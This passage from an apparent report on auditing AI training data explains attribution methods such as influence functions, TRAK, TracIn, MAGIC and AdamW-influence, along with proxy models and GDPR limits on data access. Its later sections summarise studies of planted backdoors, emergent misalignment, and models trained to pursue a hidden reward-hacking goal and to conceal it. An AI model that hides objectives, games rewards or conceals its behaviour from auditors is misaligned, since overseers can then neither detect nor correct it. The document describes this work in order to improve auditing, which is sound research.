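Wang and colleagues used EK-FAC to cut the iterative method to only hundreds of steps. They judged the attribution scores by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To calculate it, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and compare the ranking of the actual outputs with the ranking the attribution scores predict. An LDS of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the attribution scores over models trained with different seeds. An auditor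 can do this averaging only if someone trains the extra models.

To use an influence function, an auditor needs the final weights, the examples to be scored and enough training data to estimate the curvature. Once the auditor has estimated the curvature, scoring one named example takes little compute. But finding the highest-scoring examples, or ranking batch 17 against the other batches, requires computing a gradient for every example in the training set.

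The auditor also needs the weights of the version that gave the bad advice, because the company has retrained its assistant since the incident. If the company has overwritten that version, someone has to recreate it by repeating the fine-tuning.

Even researchers with inside access have settled for studying substitute models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the Anthropic work that first combined influence functions with EK-FAC, set out to explain an assistant's answers. To limit computation, it examined pretrained models smaller than the one behind that assistant. Influence patterns changed considerably with model size, so the researchers were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized model. Their scores also concerned how such an answer became part of a pretrained model's repertoire. They could not show why the finished assistant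 gave that answer instead of another, which is closer to the question about batch 17.

### Why text and probabilities are not enough

An ordinary interface returns the assistant's text and sometimes the probability of each token. An auditor can use these probabilities to calculate the loss on the harmful answer, which is a single number. The gradient contains billions of numbers, one for each weight, that measure how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. An auditor measuring the gradient from outside would have to ask the developer to change the weights one at a time and report the new probabilities after each change.

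A backward pass produces the whole gradient at once. The program runs the text through the model, records the values that enter each layer, computes the loss and then works back from the output. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the result is

gradient for W = e₁a₁ᵀ + e₂a₂ᵀ + … + eₖaₖᵀ

with one term for each of the k tokens in the text. Here a is the input to the layer at that token, and e measures how much the loss would change if the layer's output there changed. Calculating e takes the weights of all the later layers. Grey-box access might include some of the inputs a, but an interface that shows only activations doesn't provide e.

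The auditor does not need to hold the weights. Someone with access to them has to run the backward passes on the training examples and the harmful answer, but the comparison afterwards uses only the gradients.

The bad advice also has no fixed wording, so an auditor who computes the gradient for a single answer may explain its phrasing instead of the behaviour. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, offer two solutions. The auditor can average the gradients of several answers, or can collect many answers to the same prompt, have another language model grade how strongly each shows the behaviour, and compute a gradient that favours the high-graded ones. Quirke and colleagues report that researchers used the graded version to trace emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Removing the data it identified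 reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

### TRAK and stores of projected gradients

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing one for every training example is impractical. Random projection shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. The result is a much shorter list, in which each entry is a weighted sum of all the original ones. If the list is long enough, two gradients that pointed in similar directions before the projection still do afterwards.

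TRAK, the method that lost most of its accuracy when many documents stated the same fact, does its calculations on these shortened gradients. *TRAK* (2023) describes four steps: train several models or obtain checkpoints, compute a gradient for each example, project the gradients and combine them into scores. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the formula for the last step:

scores = φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

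Here φ is the projected gradient of the output under study, and Φ is a table whose rows are the training examples' projected gradients. Q gives less weight to examples that the model already predicted confidently. The middle term, (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, replaces the inverse Hessian, but with 1,024 numbers per gradient it has only about a million entries. TRAK can run on a single set of final weights. Its scores improve when researchers average them over several models, but an auditor who receives only the released model can't do this.

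As with TrackStar, the developer can store the projected training gradients once and reuse them. Each new question then requires only a backward pass for the new answer, the same projection and a comparison with the stored gradients.

All the gradients in such a store must come from the same version of the model, and the developer must keep the seed that generated the projection, because gradients shortened by different projections can't be compared. The auditor also needs to know which document each entry represents. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an attribution library released in September, labels each stored gradient with a fingerprint of the exact input that produced it. An auditor with the training record could use these labels to find documents missing from the store. The store is still sensitive, since gradients can reveal the text they were computed from.

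Projection can also reduce accuracy. dattri-LLM tested this by removing 50 training sequences one at a time, repeating the training run after each removal and checking whether the scores ranked the effects correctly. Compression raised EK-FAC's rank correlation slightly for GPT-2, from 0.66 to 0.70, but lowered it for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, from 0.40 to 0.30. Quirke and colleagues' library can avoid this loss by comparing full gradients as it computes them and saving only the scores. But the auditor then has to choose the questions in advance, and every new one requires another pass over all the training data.

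### TracIn and the choice of checkpoints

Final-weight methods treat the finished model as if the order of training made no difference. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, instead adds up what each example did when the model trained on it. It assumes the simplest training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights by the gradient multiplied by a step size called the learning rate, η. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows, a step on example z lowers the loss on another text by approximately

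η × (gradient for the text · gradient for z)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up.

Ideally, TracIn would add up this quantity for every step that used z. That would require the weights from all those steps, so in practice it uses saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z) = Σ ηc × (qc · gc)

The sum runs over the checkpoints c, with both gradients recalculated at each one. This version doesn't need a Hessian or an optimizer state. It treats each checkpoint as representative of the training around it, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that it also assumes the model was trained on every example once between checkpoints. If the company trained on batch 17 three times and the other batches once, the auditor would have to count the repeats separately.

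To save computation, researchers often use only the last checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to a single comparison of gradients known as GradDot, but this can change the result. Suppose the dot product of the gradients for one conversation and the harmful answer is 6 at an early checkpoint, 2 in the middle and −1 at the end, with a learning rate of 0.01 throughout. TracIn gives 0.01 × (6 + 2 − 1) = 0.07, which suggests that training on the conversation made the harmful answer more likely. The last checkpoint alone gives −0.01, which suggests the opposite. The auditor should therefore choose the checkpoints, or at least know which ones the developer left out.

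Another weakness is that examples with unusually large gradients can score highly against almost any output, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*. An odd or badly formatted conversation could therefore rank near the top even if it has little to do with medicine.

### Following an example to the end of training

TracIn also ignores what happens after a step. A conversation may push the weights towards the bad advice early in fine-tuning, and later examples may push them back. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, accounted for this with a method called SGD-influence. For an example z that the model used at step s, the estimated effect is

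score(z) = (ηₛ/B) · qᵀ Aₙ Aₙ₋₁ … Aₛ₊₁ g, where Aₜ = I − ηₜHₜ

B is the number of examples in each step, n is the last step, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The gradient g is computed from the weights at step s, and q from the final weights. Each matrix A describes how one later step alters the original change to the weights.

In a single direction, each A is a number. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, A is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so about 11% of the push remains after ten steps (0.8¹⁰). In a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, about 99% remains after the same ten steps. This fading would help explain why documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in a training stage had lost most of their effect by its end.

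Hara and colleagues calculated the product without constructing the matrices. During training, their program saved the weights, the learning rate and the list of examples used at every step. It then started from the output of interest and worked back through the steps, updating one vector and scoring each example when it reached the step that had used it. They compared the results with leave-one-out retraining, but only for small models trained on 200 examples. Saving all the weights at every step is manageable at that size, but modern developers save them only occasionally.

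MAGIC goes further by calculating the influence function exactly, through the whole of training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat a training run as one long formula. Its inputs include a weight for every training example, all set to 1, and its output is the loss on the text under study. MAGIC calculates how the output would change if each of these weights changed slightly:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the final state of training. For the Adam training algorithm, the state consists of the model's weights and two running averages.
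2. Load the state and the examples from the step before.
3. Work out how much each of those examples contributed to the output through that step.
4. Carry the gradient back through the step, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.

MAGIC predicts the results of retraining far more accurately than earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, and retrained it repeatedly, each time without a random 1% of the data. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. In Quirke and colleagues' test, which used 400 retrainings of GPT-2, MAGIC scored 0.983 and EK-FAC 0.257. SOURCE, which approximates the backward calculation from a small number of checkpoints, scored 0.387. TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues ran on a full pretraining corpus, scored 0.184.

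MAGIC's predictions are also better suited to an audit because they concern one particular model, such as the assistant that the company released. MAGIC achieves this by fixing the starting weights, the data order and all other randomness, whereas most methods describe what a training recipe does on average.

Exact attribution depends on being able to repeat the training run. An auditor who has the starting weights, the data in its training order, the settings and deterministic code can replay the run to recreate the intermediate states, so the developer need not have saved them all. This is realistic for a fine-tuning run. Quirke and colleagues advise that when only a model's final checkpoint is available, as with Llama and Qwen, methods such as MAGIC and SOURCE are useful only for fine-tuning that the researchers carry out themselves. In that case, the methods can't cover pretraining.

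MAGIC has three other limitations. Each output takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining fifty harmful answers separately would take about 150 to 250 times as much. The method also works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on the result, which isn't true of many standard training routines. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of earlier training were enough to make the effects smooth, so fine-tuning a pretrained model may already meet this condition. Finally, the predictions get worse as the share of data removed grows from 1% to 20%. If batch 17 is a large part of the fine-tuning set, retraining without it is a better test of its total effect.

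### How Adam can reverse a ranking

TracIn and SGD-influence assume that training used plain SGD. Developers almost always train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam algorithm, which keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages recent gradients. The other, v, averages their squares and so records how large the gradients for that weight have typically been:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

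vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Adam moves each weight in proportion to m ÷ √v, with small corrections. The step is therefore smaller, relative to the gradient, for weights that usually get large gradients than for weights that usually get small ones. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Adam's scaling can reverse the order of two training examples. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient for the harmful answer is (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (4, 0), and B has (0, 1). Their dot products with the harmful answer's gradient are 4 and 1, so A ranks first. Adam divides each gradient by √v, which is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. The dot products then become 1 and 2, so B ranks first.

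| Example | Gradient | Product with (1, 1) | Gradient ÷ Adam's scale | Product with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | 2 |

A ranks first by plain gradient, 4 to 1, but B ranks first, 2 to 1, after dividing by Adam's scale. A's gradient is large, but that is normal for the first weight, so Adam takes a modest step. B affects a weight whose gradients are usually small, so Adam doubles its effect. This calculation omits momentum (the averaging in m) and each training example's own effect on the scale, but a full one has to include both.

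The auditor also needs the scales from the step at which the model trained on each example. Suppose both scales have drifted to 1 by the end of training. An auditor who has only the final optimizer state would divide by (1, 1), which changes nothing, and would wrongly put A first again.

The optimizer state to save also depends on the training algorithm. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) derives how five algorithms transform the gradient of a single example. Of these, AdamW uses the average of squared gradients, Sophia an estimate of curvature, and Muon a matrix of accumulated momentum. Lion mixes the gradient with past momentum and keeps only the sign of each entry. Because momentum usually outweighs any one example's gradient in Lion, very different examples can get almost the same score. An auditor therefore has to know which algorithm produced the optimizer state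 they receive.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) compares AdamW-influence with SGD-influence on models trained with AdamW. AdamW-influence follows each example's effect through the weights and both of Adam's averages. For each language model, the researchers picked 50 training examples at random, removed each one from the step that had used it, repeated the rest of the run and measured the change in loss on 256 test texts. They calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each method's scores.

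| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 passages from Wikipedia | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 instructions with answers | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Modelling AdamW's state roughly doubled the correlation in most of these tests. When Deng and colleagues trained small image classifiers with plain SGD instead, SGD-influence did better than AdamW-influence in every case, which shows that the gain comes from matching the attribution method to the training algorithm. In one case, SGD-influence scored 0.707 and AdamW-influence scored 0.047.

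Accuracy fell as the learning rate rose, even with the right optimizer. Both methods assume that removing an example changes each later step by an amount proportional to the original change. This approximation is good only for small steps, and its errors build up over the run. At the highest learning rate, increasing the number of GPT-2 training passages from 512 to 1,024, with longer passages in both cases, cut the correlation for AdamW-influence from 0.672 to 0.327. The correlation barely changed at the lowest learning rate. Scores were also more accurate for examples used late in training than for those used early.

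These runs had at most a few hundred steps. They suggest that AdamW-influence would work best on a brief, gentle fine-tuning run. Scores for the early part of a long pretraining run would be much less trustworthy, even if the developer had saved everything.

### What to save before training starts

AdamW-influence needs the gradient of each example and both of Adam's averages at every step, along with the learning rates and Adam's other settings. The dattri-LLM paper concludes that the optimizer's adjustment has to happen during training, because it depends on the state at the step that used the example. Replaying the run exactly would also work. If neither is possible, an auditor has to use a less accurate method.

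Even with Adam's scales, an auditor can't correct an ordinary store of gradients after projection, because Adam scales each entry separately and projection mixes the entries together. In the two-weight example, suppose the store had kept only the sum of each gradient's entries, 4 for A and 1 for B. The auditor couldn't tell whether to divide A's 4 by 4 or by 0.5. Liu, Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by saving a random selection of the original entries, with the matching entries of m and v. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, keeping 512 entries per layer in each of ten selections gave a rank correlation with retraining of 0.44, and keeping 8,192 gave 0.63. Uncompressed EK-FAC, which doesn't use the optimizer state, reached 0.40 in the same test.

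Saving only the model's weights isn't enough, even if the developer does it often. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, compared pairs of training runs that differed in the gradient of a single step, and showed that part of a step's effect can remain in Adam's running averages and reach the weights only later. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, a gradient still has 35% of its original share in m, the average of past gradients, after ten steps. With β₂ = 0.999, it keeps 37% of its share in v, the average of squared gradients, after a thousand. Two checkpoints with identical weights but different averages will therefore develop differently, so an auditor who restarts training from the weights alone won't reproduce the original run.

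At every step, Liu and Sharma's system records a fingerprint that covers the optimizer state. An auditor could use these fingerprints to confirm that a copy of the state is genuine, but nobody can recover the state from them, so the developer still has to keep a copy or be able to recreate it.

Before training starts, the developer has to choose between two plans. It can record the gradients and optimizer states during the run, perhaps for a random selection of weights. Or it can save complete checkpoints, including the optimizer state, at intervals and make the run repeatable, so that someone can recreate the steps between them. The second plan takes less storage and suits fine-tuning, where a replay is short. Recording is more attractive for a long pretraining run, because small numerical differences between chips can make a replay inaccurate, but a full copy of the state at every step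 would be enormous.

Neither plan requires the developer to know what an auditor will ask. The saved training gradients can be used for any later question. But a contract signed after an incident can't supply records that the developer never made, so an agreement that provides for independent attribution should specify which states to save, how often to save them and how long to keep them.

The dattri-LLM library can already record gradients while a developer's existing training program runs, without changes to the training loop. Its creators did this with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, although for only 16 steps. They also ran three methods that use only final weights (GradDot, EK-FAC and K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds) on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four Nvidia H200 chips. Each of those runs scored 512 short passages and measured only speed and memory,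 so they show that the calculation is feasible at this size but not whether the scores are accurate. They did not include AdamW-influence, which, without compression, ran out of memory on a single chip with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### What each method requires

All the methods in the table also need the training examples. "Every step" means the developer must have saved the material or be able to recreate it by exact replay.

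| Method | Weights | Optimizer state | Other details of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final | None | Training data for estimating curvature |
| TRAK | Final; several models or checkpoints for better accuracy | None | None |
| TrackStar | Final | Average of squared gradients at the same checkpoint | Training data for estimating curvature |
| GradDot | Final | None | None |
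| TracIn | Several checkpoints | None | Learning rates; number of repeats |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints spread over the run | None in its basic form | Learning rates; length of each stretch of training |
| SGD-influence | Every step | None, because it assumes plain SGD | Data order; learning rates |
| MAGIC | Every step | Every step | Data order; all settings and seeds; repeatable training code |
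| AdamW-influence | Final, plus per-example gradients from every step | Every step | Data order; learning rates; Adam's settings |

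## What attribution can still do with partial access

An auditor who has the training data but not the weights can train a stand-in, called a proxy model, and run attribution on that. For batch 17, the auditor would fine-tune an available model on the company's whole fine-tuning set, check that this proxy also gives the bad medical advice, and compute attribution scores from its gradients. The auditor has to assume that the same conversations pushed both the proxy and the company's assistant towards the advice.

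### Training a stand-in

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They describe five situations in which an outsider has all the training data but can't access the trained model.

| What the outsider has besides the data | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|
| The type of architecture, and queries | Train a proxy of the same type, with or without distillation |
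| The type of architecture only | Train a proxy of the same type |
| Queries only | Guess an architecture and use distillation |
| Nothing | Guess an architecture |
| The full design, but no computing power to train it | Score the examples on an untrained or merely pretrained model |

Auditors can use query access for distillation, which trains the proxy to match both the correct answers and the target model's output probabilities.

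The researchers used three target models: ResNet-9, trained on 5,000 images to tell cats from dogs; Music Transformer, trained on 5,000 pieces of piano music; and GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from Wikipedia. They trained proxies on the same data and scored the examples with TRAK, averaging over five or ten models. They then retrained each target on 50 random subsets of its data to calculate the LDS of each proxy's scores.

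| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| | Narrower version | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| | Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| | Tiny version | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same architecture | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
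| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2 | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

The proxy's structure mattered more than its size. A proxy with a quarter of ResNet-9's weights kept most of the score, and one with 1.5% of them kept about two thirds. ResNet-18 did much worse, although it has more than twice as many weights as the target. The deeper version of ResNet-9, which is about as large as ResNet-18 but follows the original's pattern, scored nearly three times as high as ResNet-18.

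Distillation barely helped, although Zhang and colleagues confirmed that it had brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's. Two models can give similar answers and still have different gradients.

An auditor would therefore gain more from a description of the architecture than from a user account on the company's interface, but the description has to be fairly detailed. ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9, and the 9-layer Music Transformer has only three more layers than its target, yet it lost more than a third of the score. Knowing only that a chat assistant is a transformer, as nearly all of them are, probably wouldn't be enough.

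In the GPT-2 test, DistilGPT2 did almost as well as GPT-2 itself, but an LDS of 0.169 is low to begin with, so the proxy preserved nearly all of a weak signal. The proxies also had an advantage that an outsider wouldn't get. The same-architecture proxy started from the same pretrained weights as the target, and DistilGPT2 is a compressed copy of GPT-2. TinyStories-GPT2, pretrained separately on simple stories, is closer to what an outsider could find for a proprietary model. It scored 0.104, though it is also far smaller.

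All three target models are tiny by current standards, with at most 124 million weights each. The experiments also assume that the outsider has the complete training set, for which there is no substitute.

LDS also tests how well the scores describe the target's training recipe, not the one assistant the auditor is investigating, because each of the 50 retrained models had its own subset of the data and its own randomness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for measures suited to a single model. The difference can be large. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that the same training data can produce both a discriminatory hiring system and a fair one.

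Oddly, TRAK scores computed on GPT-2 before any fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182 (last row of the first table), slightly better than the 0.161 for scores computed afterwards. If a company built its assistant on a model with public weights, an auditor could therefore score the fine-tuning data without repeating the fine-tuning. But the result is also a reason for caution, because a method that does as well on a model that has never trained on the data can't be measuring much about what happened in one particular training run.

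### How small a proxy can be

Training a proxy the size of a commercial model would cost about as much as training the original, so the auditor will want a smaller one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* compares language models with 40 million to 760 million weights, each trained on ten different datasets, to see whether a dataset that lowers a small model's loss on a test also lowers the large model's. On six tests, it generally did, even for 57-million-weight models trained with 175 times less compute than the large one. With 370 times less compute, the agreement weakened on two question-answering tests.

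A small model didn't need to be good at a task to be informative. On two multiple-choice tests, some of the proxies did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with the large model's from one dataset to the next. So even if a small proxy never gave coherent medical advice, its loss on the assistant's harmful answer could still show which data made that answer more likely.

These experiments changed whole datasets, which matches the dispute over batch 17 more closely than scoring single conversations does. An auditor could train small models with and without each batch and compare their losses on the bad advice.

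The same paper tests attribution to single examples only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, TRAK scores from proxies 1,000 times smaller than the target had an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the target itself. The proxies were all ResNets that differed in width. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that narrowing a network does less harm than changing its structure, but it also means whoever builds the proxy must already know the target's design.

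### Borrowed scores for bad advice

A newer experiment comes much closer to the batch 17 case. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The resulting model gave harmful answers about 45% of the time to 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. Removing a random fifth of the training examples before fine-tuning hardly changed this rate. Removing the fifth that influence functions ranked highest lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised it to almost 55%.

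The researchers then filtered OLMo's training data using scores computed on models from the Qwen and Llama families. These scores usually separated more harmful examples from less harmful ones, but not as well as OLMo's own scores did. The same happened when they fine-tuned a Qwen or Llama model on data filtered with other models' scores.

The rankings often differed between models. On a similar set of bad advice about cars, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for two runs of the same model with different seeds. On career and education advice, some pairs had negative correlations, so one model tended to rank highly what the other ranked low.

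Models from the same family or of similar size did not clearly agree more with each other, which complicates the advice to match the architecture. All of these models are transformers, but their developers pretrained them on different data, and that may matter more once the basic design is the same. An auditor who knows the assistant's architecture but lacks its pretrained weights could get a seriously misleading ranking from a proxy.

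An auditor may not need a proxy to find harmful training examples. Paulo and colleagues also tried WildGuard, an existing classifier that judges whether a text is harmful without any access to the model under study. In a training set that was half good and half bad advice, it ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for influence functions. An auditor could use such a classifier to check whether batch 9 contains dangerous medical advice too. WildGuard was less useful for judging which bad examples did the most damage. In the set made up entirely of bad career advice, removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

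*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for rankings borrowed from another model. It examines which fine-tuning examples affect how readily a model says that a question has no answer. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones. Each list held 2.5% of the data, so chance would give an overlap of about 2.5%. The researchers then used the small model's ranking to select examples, rewrote the answers to teach or discourage this response, and trained three other models on the result. This generally changed behaviour much more than rewriting random examples did.

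But Luo and colleagues also tried deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight, changes whose effects an influence score is supposed to predict. The effects were erratic and no better than with random examples, even when they used a model's own ranking. They changed a far smaller share of the data than Paulo and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference. Their results support using a small model to decide which examples to rewrite, but they are weak evidence that those examples caused the original behaviour.

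### Fine-tuning through the developer's interface

Some companies let customers fine-tune a proprietary model without seeing its weights, and this permits a limited form of attribution on the real model. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, fine-tune K copies of the model, each on a different random subset of the examples, and measure every copy's loss on each training example and on the output under study. An example scores high if its loss tends to rise and fall together with the output's:

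score(z) = [(L₁(z) − L̄(z)) × (L₁(q) − L̄(q)) + … + (L_K(z) − L̄(z)) × (L_K(q) − L̄(q))] ÷ (K − 1)

L₁(z) is the first copy's loss on example z, L₁(q) is its loss on the output, and L̄ is the average loss over all K copies. Suppose three copies have losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 on one conversation and 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 on the harmful answer. The score is (0.02 + 0 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.02. A conversation with the same loss in all three copies would score zero. In practice, the researchers use the correlation, which also divides by how much each loss varies across copies.

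The method needs only permission to fine-tune the model and an interface that reports the probabilities of given texts, so it works without gradients. Pan and colleagues found that, on a small image classifier, this partial access lowered the LDS only slightly compared with full access.

The researchers also tried the method on OpenAI models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 exam questions and planted a backdoor in 500 of them, so that the word "BlackMagic" in a question triggered a refusal. When they set off the backdoor, the top-ranked training examples consistently included planted ones. This is an easy test, because a text search for the trigger word would have found the same examples. The researchers also showed sample cases instead of measuring accuracy.

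The method can only score fine-tuning data that the outsider supplies, not the data OpenAI used to train the models. In the batch 17 case, it would work if the company gave the auditor its fine-tuning set and a fine-tuning interface to the pretrained model underlying the assistant. With that much access, the auditor could also test batch 17's effect more directly by fine-tuning without it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

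One experiment let teams of human auditors work with different amounts of access to the same model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring rule that rewards a model during training), and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. A team with the weights and the training data was among the successes, while the team limited to queries through an interface failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

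This suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team worked without it. The game also tested auditing as a whole, so it can't show what attribution contributed, or whether access to the weights or the data mattered more. The teams were also looking for an unknown behaviour, whereas in the batch 17 case everyone knows the behaviour and disputes its cause.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor and 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58% without access to the target's internals. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many opening passages, and the target continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's activations were less effective, and some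 did worse than chat alone.

None of the tools gave the agent access to the training data, but some of the successful ones worked by drawing out traces of it. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, from which the agent could tell where to look. If such traces help this much, the training data may have mattered more than the weights in the earlier game, though nobody tested that directly. But on the models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the most thorough training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

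### Trading access for queries and computing power

If a company refuses one kind of access, an auditor might ask for more of something else. Goyal and colleagues measured how far such trades work by training a small neural network, which they call a probe, to carry out an audit. They varied the probe's size, how much of the target model it could see, and how much data it could use, meaning queries and the target's responses rather than the target's training data. They then looked for combinations of these resources that gave equally good audits.

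What helped most depended on the task. For the first task, estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups on average, more queries and a larger probe helped most. Access to the model's internals added little because the classifier's decisions already contain the information needed.

The second task was to detect when a developer had reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. A probe with access only to the classifier's yes-or-no decision did no better than guessing, however many queries it used. Access to the model's raw scores and inner layers helped most. With some of that access, more queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

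In the third task, detecting lies by four language models, transcripts and access to inner layers could partly substitute for each other. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the inner layers, the probe ranked a lie above an honest reply 90% of the time on average. With one inner layer and only 100 transcripts, it did so 92% of the time. Starting from 100 transcripts, adding one layer therefore helped slightly more than using thirty times as many transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the figure was 98%. Further layers added almost nothing for most of the models.

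These rates hold only under narrow conditions. For one of the four models, Mistral, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. The rate for probes with full access fell from 99% to 67% on kinds of lies that were not in their training.

Goyal and colleagues did not include attribution among their three tasks, and they leave access to weights and training data for future work. Their second task is probably the best guide to what would happen if an auditor had no training data, because no number of queries can produce scores for documents the auditor doesn't have. Lacking the weights is more like the third task. An auditor who has the data can partly make up for missing weights by using computing power and details of the architecture to train proxy models. Zhang and colleagues' small models suggest that this can work well with little computing power, but Paulo and colleagues' results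 on bad advice suggest that attribution with even a capable proxy may identify different examples.

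## Privacy, trade-secret and security objections

Because proxies can point to the wrong examples, an auditor who wants to dispute the company's account of batch 17 will ask for the real conversations and the real weights. The company may refuse because the data may contain other people's private information, the way it assembled the data may be a trade secret, and every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. Most of these objections are stronger against giving the auditor copies than against running the auditor's calculation on the originals.

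### Personal data in the corpus

A corpus scraped from the web contains names, addresses and illnesses people have described on forums. A fine-tuning set may also contain real conversations with users, and someone who asked a chatbot about coming off an antidepressant did not expect an auditor to read the question. A publisher that licenses its archive to a company for training has not necessarily agreed to let the company share it with others.

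Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, giving an auditor access to personal data counts as processing, so the company needs a legal basis for it. The company can't ask everyone named in a web corpus for consent. A legal duty to disclose would be a valid basis, but it has to come from EU or national law, so the voluntary White House accord doesn't qualify. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires that the company have a lawful purpose, that it need the data to achieve that purpose, and that the interests of the people concerned not outweigh it. Finding out why an assistant tells patients to stop their medicine is a strong purpose. But the disclosure could still go beyond what is necessary, for example if the company opened its whole web corpus when the fine-tuning set would have answered the question.

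Health information has extra protection, and legitimate interests alone are not enough to justify using it. One exception covers information that people have plainly made public themselves, which may apply to some forum posts but not to a private chat. Others cover explicit consent and, where a law provides for it, research or a substantial public interest. It may be difficult to justify using real conversations about medicines in a privately arranged audit under any of these exceptions, and this is the hardest part of the privacy objection to answer.

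If the auditor only follows the company's instructions, the GDPR treats it as a "processor", and the two must sign a contract limiting how the auditor uses the personal data. A more independent auditor, which chooses the questions and the method, looks more like a "controller" and has more legal duties. It needs its own legal basis for using the data and must normally tell people that it has their data, unless that would take disproportionate effort. The company will probably have to assess the privacy risks in writing before the audit, and sending the data outside the EU requires further safeguards.

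The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and to request access to it, including its source code. Those experts would have a legal mandate, which is a firmer basis than a voluntary accord, where an auditor has only a contract. The provision does not mention training data, though.

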